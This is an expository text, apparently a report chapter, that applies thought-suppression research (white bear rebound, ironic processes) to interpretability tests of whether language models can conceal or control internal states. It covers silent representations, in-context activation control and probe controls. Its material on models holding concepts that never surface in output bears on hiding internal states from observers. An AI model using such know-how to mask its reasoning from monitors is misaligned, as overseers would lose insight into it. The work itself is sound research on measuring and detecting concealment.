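Wegner's best-known experiment, reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987), concerns suppressing thoughts rather than expressions. Students said aloud whatever came into their heads for five minutes and rang a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of a white bear. Those who were trying not to think of one still rang the bell more than once a minute on average. When they were then told to think of a white bear, they did so more often than students who had received that instruction from the start. Psychologists call this increase the rebound effect.

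In a second experiment, the researchers told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and these students showed a smaller rebound. The researchers suggested that people without a planned distraction turn to whatever is at hand, such as the lamp, the door or their plans for the evening, and that each of these then becomes associated with the bear and can bring it back.

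In *Ironic Processes of Mental Control* (1994), Wegner proposed a more general theory, in which avoiding a thought involves two processes. The first is a conscious, effortful search for other things to think about. The second is monitoring for the unwanted thought, so that the search can restart if the thought appears. Monitoring takes little effort and is mostly unconscious, but it keeps the mind sensitive to the very thought the person wants to avoid. The search usually works well enough. But if the person also has to do something demanding, such as remembering a long number, the search falters while the monitoring continues. The unwanted thought should then come to mind *more* easily than if the person had not tried to avoid it.

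In *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts*, Wegner and Erber (1992) asked people either to avoid thinking of a word such as "house" or to concentrate on it, then gave them word-association prompts such as "home". Under time pressure, people trying to avoid the word responded with it more often than people concentrating on it.

Two meta-analyses found that suppressed thoughts tend to rebound after people stop suppressing them. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) combined 28 controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies and found that the rebound occurred whether or not people had a second task to occupy them. The thought became more frequent during suppression only when people had a second task. The size of the effects also depended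 on how researchers measured the thought's return.

The popular claim that trying not to think of something makes you think of it more is therefore wrong for someone who has nothing else to do at the time. The rebound afterwards and the effect of mental load are more dependable, and both are strong enough to use as tests of thought suppression. A fair comparison requires mentioning the white bear to both groups and telling only one of them not to think of it.

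A rebound is harder to interpret when someone is hiding an emotion, since Dana can write a polite email without trying to forget the leak. Lane and Wegner (1995) proposed in *The Cognitive Consequences of Secrecy* that people with a secret often try not to think about it for fear of letting it slip, and that this makes the secret intrude on their thoughts. If they are right, a rebound after concealment suggests that the person was trying to keep the secret out of her mind as well as her speech. The absence of a rebound wouldn't show that she had reappraised, because she may have been thinking about the secret the whole time.

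## How can these findings be turned into tests on a model?

People's reports of their feelings distinguish reappraisal from expressive suppression better than any other measure, but a language model's reports are very weak evidence. If a researcher asks how angry Dana is, the model's answer may be based on the word "furious" in its prompt. However, researchers can examine and alter a model in ways that psychologists can't with a person. They can record its activations at every layer and token, rerun the prompt with one sentence changed, and remove the anger direction halfway through the email to see what happens. To learn anything from these tests, they have to decide beforehand what results they would expect if the anger had stayed and if it had gone.

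### Five things that could happen to Dana's anger

While the model writes Dana's polite email, the representation of anger might stay active through the middle layers and fade only in the late layers, where the model chooses the next word. This pattern, called blocking here, is the closest match to expressive suppression.

Alternatively, another emotion might replace the anger, such as sympathy for a landlord who has just come out of hospital. This would resemble reappraisal, but a model could also switch to calm just because polite emails usually sound calm, so a strict test would also check whether the model now represents the landlord differently.

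A third possibility is that the anger never becomes active while the model writes the email, because the model may only need to represent the leak and the proposed visit on Thursday. The human equivalent is distraction, which the process model classes as attentional deployment.

The anger might also stay active along a different direction from the usual one. Two findings by Sofroniew and colleagues give some reason to take this recoding seriously. In dialogues, Sonnet 4.5 represents an emotion along one direction when the current speaker has it and along another, nearly perpendicular direction when the other speaker does. The model also has a representation of "deflected" emotion, for characters who stay outwardly calm when they would normally show anger. A probe for ordinary anger could miss a state like that.

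Finally, the model might retrieve the anger from earlier text when it becomes relevant instead of keeping it active throughout, like a person who feels nothing until she rereads her old messages to the landlord. Attention stores a key vector and a value vector for each token. Later tokens use the key to find the earlier token and copy information from its value. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one, but it might be stored in these vectors.

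These outcomes can occur together. For example, a model could retrieve the anger whenever the email mentions the landlord and then block it before it affects the wording. The table shows the results expected if each outcome occurred alone, compared with the no-instruction baseline.

| Test | Blocking | Replacement | Absence | Recoding | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By layer | Anger high in middle layers, near baseline by the last | Anger low from the middle layers on; another state high | Near baseline at every layer | Near baseline on the usual direction, high on a new one | Near baseline at most tokens; rises in later layers at a few |
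| By token position | High through most of the email | New state high from the start | Near baseline even where the email mentions the landlord | New direction high through most of the email | Short peaks where the anger is relevant |
| Under steering | Removing anger reduces leakage; disabling the block releases it | Removing the new state changes the tone | Removing anger does nothing; adding it makes the email angrier | Only removing the new direction has an effect | Cutting attention to the prompt abolishes the peaks |
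| Leakage | Traces of anger | Traces of the new state | None beyond baseline | Perhaps signs of hiding rather than of anger | Traces near the peaks |
| Under a harder task | More leakage, if blocking and the task compete | Little change once the new state is in place | No change | No clear prediction | Fewer peaks, if the task draws attention away from the prompt |
| After the ban is lifted | Anger appears at once | Writing stays milder than after blocking | Anger appears only if the new topic calls for it | Activity returns to the usual direction | Anger appears if the model can still attend to the prompt |

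The layer profile is the best way to recognise blocking, but early layers mostly reflect the words the model has just read. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "feeling" and "not feeling" a positive emotion produced similar activity at the emotion word in early layers, and that activity for the negated version dropped close to zero only in later layers. High anger in the first few layers would therefore be weak evidence of blocking.

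A concept can also be strong close to the output without appearing in the text. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. In 19 of the models, the instruction had its largest effect in the last 15 per cent of the layers. Blocking may therefore happen in the last few layers of one model and much earlier in another, so a test has to measure the concept's strength across all the layers.

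Timing is ambiguous in another way. In the process model, reappraisal acts early and expressive suppression acts late, but in a transformer "early" can mean an early layer or an early token. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model starts its reply. Readings there predicted the emotion in the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). If the model replaces Dana's anger, it may have done so before it writes "Dear", so it is worth taking a separate reading at that colon, much as Gross measured people's arousal in the minute before the film.

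Lifting the ban is the least informative of the six tests, because the model can still read about Dana's fury in the prompt. If the researcher asks for her private diary entry after the polite email, the diary will probably be furious whatever happened during the email. The test becomes useful with a comparison group, as in Wegner's experiment. The same model would read the same prompt, write something neutral without any ban, and then write the diary. If the diary is angrier after concealment than after neutral writing, that is a rebound.

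*Don't Think of the White Bear* uses the word "rebound" for something slightly different, since its ban is still in force during the measurement. Its prompts give a topic, ban a word and then insert up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The study then measures the model's probability for the banned word and compares it with the probability after a prompt of the same length without the ban. If the probability is 2 per cent without the ban and 0.5 per cent with it, the ban has made the word four times less likely, a difference of 2 bits on a base-2 logarithmic scale. If the ban makes the word more likely, it has backfired. This score can detect leakage even when the model never writes the banned word.

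### An index for comparing conditions

To compare conditions, it helps to put the readings on a common scale. Imagine four prompts containing the same complaint about the leak. The baseline prompt leaves out the fury. The express prompt lets Dana show it, the conceal prompt tells her to hide it, and the reframe prompt gives her a reason to be less angry. An index for the concealed anger would be

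R = (conceal − baseline) / (express − baseline)

where each term is the average projection onto the anger direction, at matched tokens and the same layer. R is an illustration and not an established measure. It is 0 when the concealed anger is no more active than in the baseline, and 1 when it is as active as when Dana shows it openly. A value above 1 would mean that hiding the anger made it more active than showing it, which is close to how Ramnauth and Scassellati define the strong form of the white bear effect. Putting the reframe reading in place of the conceal reading gives the same index for reframing.

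With some invented numbers:

| Layer | Baseline | Express | Conceal | Reframe | R, conceal | R, reframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Final | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.4 | not measured | 0.05 | not measured |

In the middle layer, concealment gives (6.6 − 1.0) / (8.0 − 1.0) = 0.80 and reframing gives (2.4 − 1.0) / (8.0 − 1.0) = 0.20. In the final layer, concealment gives (1.4 − 1.0) / (9.0 − 1.0) = 0.05. Under concealment, most of the anger remains in the middle layer and almost none in the final layer, as blocking predicts.

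Most of the evidence comes from the middle layer. A model that writes a polite email must give angry words low probabilities, so R in the final layer will probably be low whatever happened earlier. The reframe condition is needed to show that the measure can detect a reduction. If R were also 0.80 in that condition, either the reframing had not worked or the direction was responding to something that all the angry prompts share, such as the word "furious".

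A low R in the middle layer would be much harder to interpret. If the conceal reading there had been 1.35, R would be 0.05, which would make blocking in the late layers unlikely but leave the other four outcomes possible.

Replacement would increase activity along other directions, such as calm and sympathy, so the researcher has to measure those too. Recoding can leave the original direction with no activity to measure. In the three-number residual stream from earlier, anger lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) is at right angles to it. Five units of activity along this new direction come to (4, −3, 0), and the projection onto the anger direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. A model could therefore represent anger strongly along the new direction and still have an R of zero.

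Averaging R across tokens can also hide retrieval. If R is 1 at two tokens in a 40-token email and 0 at the other 38, the mean is 0.05, but plotting R at each token would show the two peaks. The remaining outcome, absence, is the hardest to establish because the evidence for it is that searches for the other outcomes found nothing.

The index also becomes unstable when there is little to conceal. If the express reading is 1.2 and the baseline 1.0, a conceal reading of 1.1 gives an R of 0.5, but the underlying difference is only 0.1 and could easily be noise. The first step should therefore be to show that the express prompt activates the anger. Reporting how much the readings normally vary also helps. Kowalski and colleagues divide each difference by the standard deviation of the no-instruction readings across their 50 sentences. If that standard deviation were 0.7, the middle-layer difference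 of 5.6 would be 8 standard deviations and the final-layer difference of 0.4 would be about 0.6. Kowalski and colleagues also warn that picking the layer with the largest effect inflates the result slightly, because the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be positive even when there is no effect.

The definition's requirement of "matched tokens" is hard to meet because angry and polite emails contain different words. Kowalski and colleagues have the model copy the same sentence in every condition and discard trials in which the copy isn't close enough. In Dana's case, the model might copy "The leak is above the kitchen window" once with her anger in the prompt and once without. Any difference in the activations then can't come from the words of the sentence. But copying is an unusual form of concealment, because the model can't reveal the anger through its choice of words. Testing for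 leakage therefore requires a separate experiment with free writing.

The result can also depend on the choice of measure. A projection depends on both the length of the residual stream and its angle to the concept direction, whereas cosine similarity depends only on the angle. In Gemma 3 27B, Kowalski and colleagues found that telling the model not to think about a concept left the cosine above baseline in the later layers, but also shortened the residual stream, which brought the projection closer to baseline. For example, if the baseline vector has length 100 and a cosine of 0.02, and the vector under the instruction has length 80 and a cosine of 0.025, both have a projection of 2. A researcher could conclude from the cosine that some of the concept remained, or from the projection that none did, so it is safer to report both.

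### What the measurements have to rule out

The prompt names whatever the model has to conceal, so it is easy to mistake signs that the model has read the name for signs that it is hiding the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati provide an example, though they do not present it this way. In one analysis, they averaged activations over the tokens associated with a concept. When the output avoids the concept, those tokens have to come from the prompt. At layer 0, before any layer has processed the tokens, the average probe score was 0.219 for prompts that left the concept out and 0.802 both for prompts that asked for it and for prompts that banned it. The equivalent of R is therefore exactly 1 at that point. The largest difference between banned and absent concepts also depended on which tokens they read. It was 0.810 with the concept's own tokens and 0.278 with only the last token.

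Kowalski and colleagues therefore average over generated tokens only. This is more complicated with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. That reasoning may contain a sentence like "Dana is furious but must not show it", which the model generated but which names the anger just as the prompt does. Researchers then have to leave the reasoning tokens out of the average too, and state whether the instruction to conceal covered the reasoning or only the answer.

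Even generated tokens can draw on the prompt through attention, so a second control should mention the concept without banning it. A third should ban something irrelevant, because a ban may change how a model writes whatever it forbids. Ramnauth and Scassellati included such bans, for example "Do not mention flowers", and scored how similar each text was to the concept being tested, such as white bears. In paired comparisons, texts scored 0.273 with no ban, 0.285 when the concept was banned, and 0.297 when something unrelated was banned. Without the unrelated ban for comparison, the rise from 0.273 to 0.285 would look like leakage.

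Neither comparison is quite fair, because the groups contain different kinds of text. About 10 per cent of the texts with no ban and 12 per cent of those with the unrelated ban named the concept, which presumably raised their scores. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that broke the ban from their analyses of banned concepts, and that group contains 375 texts, compared with 408 in the groups without a relevant ban. Excluding failures makes sense for studying successful concealment. But the model may have broken the ban when the concept was most active, so a study that excludes these texts should report how many there were and the result with them included.

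An instruction might also raise activity along many directions at once. In one experiment, Kowalski and colleagues correct for this by taking the rise in the instructed concept and subtracting the average rise in 29 concepts that the prompt did not mention. If anger rose by 3 units and 29 other emotions rose by an average of 1, only 2 units would be specific to anger.

A probe trained on angry prompts and the polite emails they produce may pick up the wording of the instruction, so its training text should come from elsewhere. Even then, the probe can still succeed on vocabulary alone. The static word vectors in *World Properties without World Models* classified twelve emotions with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Comparing the probe with a words-only classifier on Dana's emails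 would show how much the activations add. When every condition copies the same sentence, the words-only classifier can't do better than chance.

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes for parts of speech. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it, which they argued a probe could do only by memorising. A simple linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the random one, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether a probe has found the property or exploited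 something spurious.

Measuring selectivity can also change the conclusions about layers. In the same experiments, the first layer of the language model gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Anyone comparing probes for anger in the middle and final layers should check whether words are easier to memorise from one of them.

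The random labels also have to preserve any shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another, would succeed with a given state. Patching worked more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes at the main layers did better than their shuffled counterparts. An anger probe could also rely on position if the emails open with a greeting and put the complaint in the middle. The same kind of shuffle would show whether the probe had only learned to find the middle.

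Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74 per cent on random labels, even though another test had suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper offers a possible explanation, which is that the model's representations may themselves contain information that helps predict random labels, so the score may not be due entirely to the probe. Selectivity can therefore help flag a problem, but it can't establish what a probe has found.

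None of these controls shows that the concealed anger has any effect. Removing the existing anger would be a more informative test of this than adding more. Removing an equally large amount of activity along a random direction would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Another option is to patch activations from the conceal run into a baseline run and see whether the email turns cold.

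Blocking is especially hard to test for, since a perfectly blocked state has no effect on the email. A researcher would have to look for its effects elsewhere, such as in the model's answer to a later question, or find the block and disable it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* uses a method similar to the second approach. It switches off attention heads, the separate units that carry out a layer's attention step, one at a time and checks whether the banned word becomes more or less likely. If switching off a few late heads made Dana's email furious while the anger in the middle layers stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of blocking.

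### Where the comparison with people fails

Gross could compare what people said they felt with the blood flow in their fingers, which was useful partly because it didn't depend on what they said. A model has no body that reacts alongside its representations. Activity in its middle layers is hidden from someone reading the model's output, as a narrowed blood vessel would be from an observer, but that activity is the state under investigation, so it can't independently confirm that state.

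The best substitute for physiology is probably an effect on something the instruction does not cover, such as the probability of words the model did not choose. If "unacceptable" has a probability of 4 per cent at some point in the polite email and 0.5 per cent at the same point in the baseline, the anger is influencing the model even though the landlord will never see it. Concealed anger might also affect a later choice, such as whether Dana should renew her lease, since steering with emotion directions changed which activities Sonnet 4.5 preferred. The reframed prompt is again a useful comparison, because Dana's ceiling has been leaking for six weeks in both versions.

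It is harder to find a counterpart to effort in a model. A person who is monitoring her own face has less attention for other things, but a transformer processes every token with the same number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a difficult one. The attention mechanism does more computation as the text gets longer, but this happens whether or not the model is concealing anything. A reasoning model, however, can use more computation by writing more reasoning before it answers, and the length of that reasoning could serve as a rough measure of effort.

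Concealment could still compete with a task for room in the residual stream, which has a fixed number of dimensions. Kowalski and colleagues found that concepts were most active at punctuation marks and words like "the", and suggest that the model has less to represent there besides the concept. They also tested competition directly by having Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials at five levels of difficulty while thinking about a concept. Accuracy without any instruction fell from 96 per cent on the easiest problems to 11 per cent on the hardest, and thinking about a concept did not measurably lower it at any level. A third condition told the model to "think intensely" without naming a concept, which is a good way to separate the effect of thinking about a concept from the effect of following an extra instruction.

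This experiment covers one model that held a harmless concept, and blocking an emotion might be more demanding. But it suggests that unimpaired performance on other tasks should be treated as weaker evidence of a weak state in a model than in a person. If Dana could hide her fury with no effect on her memory or attention, one might suspect that she was not very furious. A model might block a strong state without doing worse on other tasks, because the layers that block it would have run anyway.

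The distracting text that *Don't Think of the White Bear* inserts is not a close match for mental load either, because it is more like delay or distraction. A person remembering a long number has to keep it in mind while she avoids the thought, but a model that reads 1,000 tokens after a ban has more text between the ban and the next word. A closer match would require the model to do something difficult while it conceals, as in the polynomial experiment.

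Another difference is that a person's anger continues from one word to the next whether or not she needs it, while a model's emotion representations mostly follow what is relevant to the next few words. The question of whether a model's anger persists may therefore have no single answer. The anger representation could stay near baseline for a whole sentence without being held back, then return at full strength in the next.

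Even so, the model has something like facial feedback. Within a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a block near the output can't reduce the anger in the middle layers. But each word the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. After three sentences thanking the landlord for his time, the model is continuing a friendly-sounding email, and the anger may fade for that reason alone. An email could begin with blocking and end with replacement, so it makes sense to measure R separately for each sentence.

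## Can a model hold a concept while writing about something else?

To conceal Dana's anger the way a poker player conceals a good hand, a model would have to keep the anger active while writing about something unrelated, and keep it from changing the text. Researchers have mostly studied the first ability on its own, using concepts such as bread and aquariums instead of emotions. If models couldn't keep a concept active while writing about something else, there would be little reason to compare them with people hiding their feelings, because they would have no state to hide.

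### The copying task

Most of the evidence comes from the task in which Lindsey told nine Claude models to copy a sentence, such as "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories", while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. As the model copied, Lindsey recorded the residual stream at each token of the sentence, at layers spaced evenly through the model. Lindsey then computed its cosine similarity with the direction for the unrelated word and averaged over the tokens to get one value per layer. The baseline was the similarity with the directions for other words, which the prompt didn't mention.

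Both prompts name the word and both produce the same sentence, so only the instruction can explain a difference between the readings.

Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Most models also stayed above baseline when told not to think about it. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed near the end. It tended to be larger in older, less capable models, which is unexpected if the task measures a skill.

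The averages don't show how much the reading varied between tokens. In 16 randomly chosen examples, it jumped at a few tokens and stayed low at the rest, with no obvious pattern to where it jumped.

Offering Opus 4.1 an incentive ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") had much the same effect as telling it to think about them. But sentences that merely affirmed or denied something about the concept, such as whether aquariums exist, produced a much smaller gap or none. The model was therefore responding to the instruction or incentive, and not just to a "no" or "don't" near the word.

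In July 2026 a replication extended the task to 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Every model represented the word above baseline when the prompt asked for it. Under "don't think", the readings were near baseline but often slightly positive. To compare models, the replicators divided each word's gap by how much it varied between sentences. They found no clear trend with size, but they had only a few models in each family and could have missed a weak one.

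### Silent representations and motor impulses

The models differed most in the final layer. In the Claude 3 models, the word's trace was still above baseline there, which Lindsey calls a motor impulse. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the trace had faded by that layer, so the representation was silent. In the replication, silent representations were clearest in the two largest Qwen models and absent from Tulu. The result can also depend on the word. In Qwen3-14B, the trace faded by the last layer for "mirrors" but not for "denim".

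The silent pattern looks more like expressive suppression, because it has the profile Dana's anger would have if it were blocked. A motor impulse is more like a laugh that has begun to show on the face.

Even a motor impulse rarely changes what the model writes. The Qwen and Gemma models in the replication usually copied the text accurately regardless of what their last layer contained. Suppose the correct next token scores 12 points more than "aquarium". Transformers turn scores into probabilities using exponentials, so "aquarium" has a probability of about e⁻¹², or 6 in a million. If the held concept adds 3 points, the word becomes twenty times more likely, but its probability is still only about e⁻⁹, or 120 in a million, so the model will almost never write it.

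A silent representation doesn't show that the model is holding anything back. Lindsey suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next word of the sentence they are copying, so that their representation of that word outweighs everything else. Suppose the aquarium component of the residual stream stays at 3 while the whole vector grows from length 30 in the middle layers to length 150 near the end. The cosine similarity then falls from 0.10 to 0.02, even though the model has removed nothing. This would be a poor match for expressive suppression, in which a person works to restrain a response.

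To look for signs of this, the replicators estimated how confident each model was at every layer, by applying its final prediction step early, and checked whether words faded sooner when confidence came sooner. The relationship was weakly positive and significant in only two models. However, the layer at which confidence arrived varied by only 0.5 to 3.8 layers from word to word, depending on the model, which left little variation to correlate with the fading. The layer at which words faded varied by 4.5 to 16.4 layers. Growing confidence may still contribute to the fade, but something else must explain why some words disappear so much earlier than others.

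### Holding a thought or rereading a note?

A model could do well on the copying task without holding the concept, by looking up "aquariums" in the prompt again at each token. Lindsey proposes a mechanism along these lines, in which the model tags parts of the text as worth attending to. The instruction to think about aquariums would add a tag that increases attention, and the instruction not to would add one that reduces it.

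A small change in the tag could have a large effect. Attention gives each earlier token a match score, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so the shares add up to 1. For example, part of the model might give "aquariums" 1 per cent of its attention when the prompt merely mentions the word. If the instruction to think about it raises the match score by 2, the share rises to about 7 per cent. If "don't think" lowers the score by 2, the share falls to about 0.14 per cent. The share never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. This arithmetic would therefore leave a faint trace of the forbidden word even without any counterpart to Wegner's monitoring process.

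The replicators favour this explanation because the effect appears in models with under a billion parameters and does not grow with size. They think such small models are unlikely to be monitoring their own thoughts. This is a good argument against treating the copying task as a test of self-monitoring, but a weaker one for tagging in particular. The replicators acknowledge that confirming tagging would require an analysis of the attention circuits. Larger models might also do something more sophisticated that produces a gap of similar size.

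If tagging is the right explanation, the jumps at scattered tokens are moments when the model looks the concept up, like a person glancing at a note. This is the outcome called retrieval in the list of things that could happen to Dana's anger. The state would still be available to the model, but people suppressing disgust keep feeling disgusted without having to look anything up.

### Control when the prompt doesn't name the concept

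Leaving the concept out of the prompt makes rereading harder. Neuroscientists do something similar in neurofeedback, where a person watches a signal derived from her own brain activity and learns to raise or lower it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) adapted this method to language models. It gave a model example sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own activations along a chosen direction, and asked for a new sentence with a particular label. The models succeeded using only the examples in the prompt, without further training.

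But suppose that the sentences with high labels are all cheerful. A model could then get the right activations just by writing another cheerful sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that the earlier results do not rule out such superficial strategies. Lindsey makes a related point about trials in which the experimenters replaced the model's output with their own text. The prompt still encouraged the model to produce words like those in the examples, and an intention to write them could have changed the activations. Lindsey's own task has a milder version of the problem, which is why its prompt says that the model need not write anything about aquariums.

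*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities. Models wrote sentences to raise or lower a score derived from activations, and saw the score after each attempt. The researchers used 42 scores, most chosen to have no obvious connection with the meaning of the text, and scaled each so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, relative to runs with random feedback. But when the same two models wrote sentences for other models to read, they moved those models' scores by similar amounts. They were good at working out which sentences scored well, and access to their own activations gave them no detectable advantage.

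In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues kept the sentence the same, so the model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. For the other three, scores under the "raise" and "lower" instructions differed by at most 2 points.

This effect is tiny compared with those in the copying task, where the prompt names the concept. The contrast fits the rereading explanation, since a model can't look up a word that isn't in the prompt. It isn't conclusive, because most of the 42 scores track directions with no plain meaning, and a person might also find it easier to think about bread than to raise an unexplained number. Still, a model's control over its activations seems to depend heavily on being told in words what to represent.

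### What a model is ready to say

A concept direction picks up everything that distinguishes aquariums from other topics. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, isolate the part that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would alter the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones. They average these effects over a thousand stretches of text to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens then turns a residual stream h into a list of words:

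word probabilities = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the vector, U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the current state would, across many contexts, make the model more likely to write at some point, though not necessarily next.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a silent representation, using a different method. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the top word in the method's readout was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Some middle layers had "thinking" and "imagery" near the top. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

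When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the list contained "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one. Neither number is in the prompt. Rereading the prompt can supply the expression, but the model must also do the calculation.

The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. The concept almost never reached the top of the list when the instruction didn't mention it. Merely mentioning it put it there on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as merely mentioning it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that for a mention, though not to zero.

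Gurnee and colleagues compare the failure of "don't think" to the white bear effect. By the stricter standard of mentioning the bear to both groups, the ban failed to undo the effect of the mention but didn't backfire. If models tag text for attention, a strongly worded prohibition may mark a word as important, which would explain why "irrelevant" worked better. But when the replicators tried the same wordings on their open models and measured ordinary concept directions, "irrelevant" gave no more control than the original instructions. The advantage may be limited to what a model is ready to say, or to Claude models.

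One result may be a sign of something like monitoring. The researchers told a model not to think about 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the list anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" on 82 per cent. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In the base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent.

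Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about reading these words as a sign that the assistant noticed it had failed, because they have not shown that the failure causes the words to appear. An instruction not to think of something might bring up the idea of failure by itself, much as "don't drop it" does. Comparing trials in which the concept surfaced with trials in which it did not would help, but in this experiment it surfaced in nearly all trials.

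The lens also reveals a limit on what instructions change. The researchers showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose in the lens's list. They also trained a separate probe to tell real Python from other code, and removed the part of it that the lens can read. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, while real Python code changed it a lot. The same thing happened when they told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, or that a noun was a verb.

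For Dana, the equivalent would be a model that is ready to write "sympathy" while its representation of the landlord's behaviour stays the same. That would not be reappraisal. But asking a model to imagine something is a weaker request than asking it to reinterpret something, and we wouldn't expect a person who imagines that a noun is a verb to start misreading it.

### Twenty-five models and six measures

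Kowalski and colleagues turned the copying task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with between 4 and 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences in combination with ten concepts, including bread, denim and volcanoes. Most of the results are in units of d′ ("d prime"), a measure from research on how well people detect faint signals:

d′ = (mean reading with the instruction − mean reading without it) / standard deviation of the readings without it

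For each layer, the researchers average d′ over the ten concepts. For the basic instructions to think or not think about a concept, they report the layer with the largest effect.

The benchmark's six measures each test a different kind of control:

| Measure | What it tests | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does the concept rise when the model should think about it? | 0.74 (GPT-OSS 120B) | 16.06 (GLM 4.6V) |
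| Suppress | Does it fall below baseline when the model should not? | −0.35 (Qwen 3-Coder) | 1.45 (Gemma 4 31B) |
| Dial Rank | Do readings follow the order of four requested intensities? | 0.35 (GPT-OSS 120B) | 1.00 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Temporal Control | Does the concept rise in the requested part of the sentence? | −0.22 (GPT-OSS 120B) | 6.77 (Olmo 3.1 32B) |
| Coverage | How much does it rise on the type of word where it rises least? | −0.54 (Qwen 3.6 27B) | 4.03 (GLM 4.6V) |
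| Layer Targeting | Does it rise at the requested layer in particular? | −0.035 (Mistral Small 3.1) | 0.054 (Qwen 3.5 397B) |

Dial Rank is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is perfect, and the other five measures are in units of d′.

Most models are very good at raising a concept. Twenty of the 25 have an Engage score above 5, and the exceptions, such as GPT-OSS 20B at 0.83, are all fairly recent. These scores are not comparable to the much smaller *d* of 0.90 for the effect of hiding an emotion on people's visible behaviour, because the human figure reflects how much people differ from each other, while a model's d′ reflects only how much its bread reading varies between neutral sentences unrelated to bread.

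The Suppress measure concerns thought suppression, since the model is told not to think about the concept. A positive score means that the concept fell below its level in the no-instruction baseline. All the scores are close to zero, so the instruction mostly just returns the concept to baseline. This is reasonable, because a model copying a sentence about a bus is not already thinking about bread, and there is no obvious sense in which it could think about bread less.

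The scores also need care because they come from the most favourable layer. Six models have negative scores, so their average reading stayed above baseline at every layer measured. A small positive score is less informative, because the dip below baseline at one layer could be due to chance and a trace of the concept could remain at others. This may partly explain why Lindsey found leftover traces in most Claude models while Kowalski and colleagues emphasise how close to baseline their models get. The studies also tested different models, and Lindsey used cosine similarity where Kowalski and colleagues used projections.

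Many models could also adjust how strongly they represented a concept. When the prompt asked for intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the readings usually rose in that order. The score depends only on the order, so readings of 2, 3, 3.1 and 9 would get a perfect score. Asking a model to think "intensely" was less reliable, and in Mistral Small 3.1 it weakened the representation.

Models had cruder control over timing. When prompted, they could represent a concept more strongly at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, with the end working best, but they couldn't switch it on precisely after the fourth word or confine it to punctuation or adjectives.

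No model could place a concept at a chosen layer. The researchers gave the layer's number and the total number of layers in the prompt, but the highest score was 0.054. This is unsurprising, because whatever one layer writes to the residual stream remains there for the next layer unless something cancels it. To represent bread at layer 20 alone, the model would have to write it there and erase it at layer 21. In Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers examined most closely, control over the presence and intensity of a concept appeared in the deeper half of the network, and a layer there can't change an earlier one.

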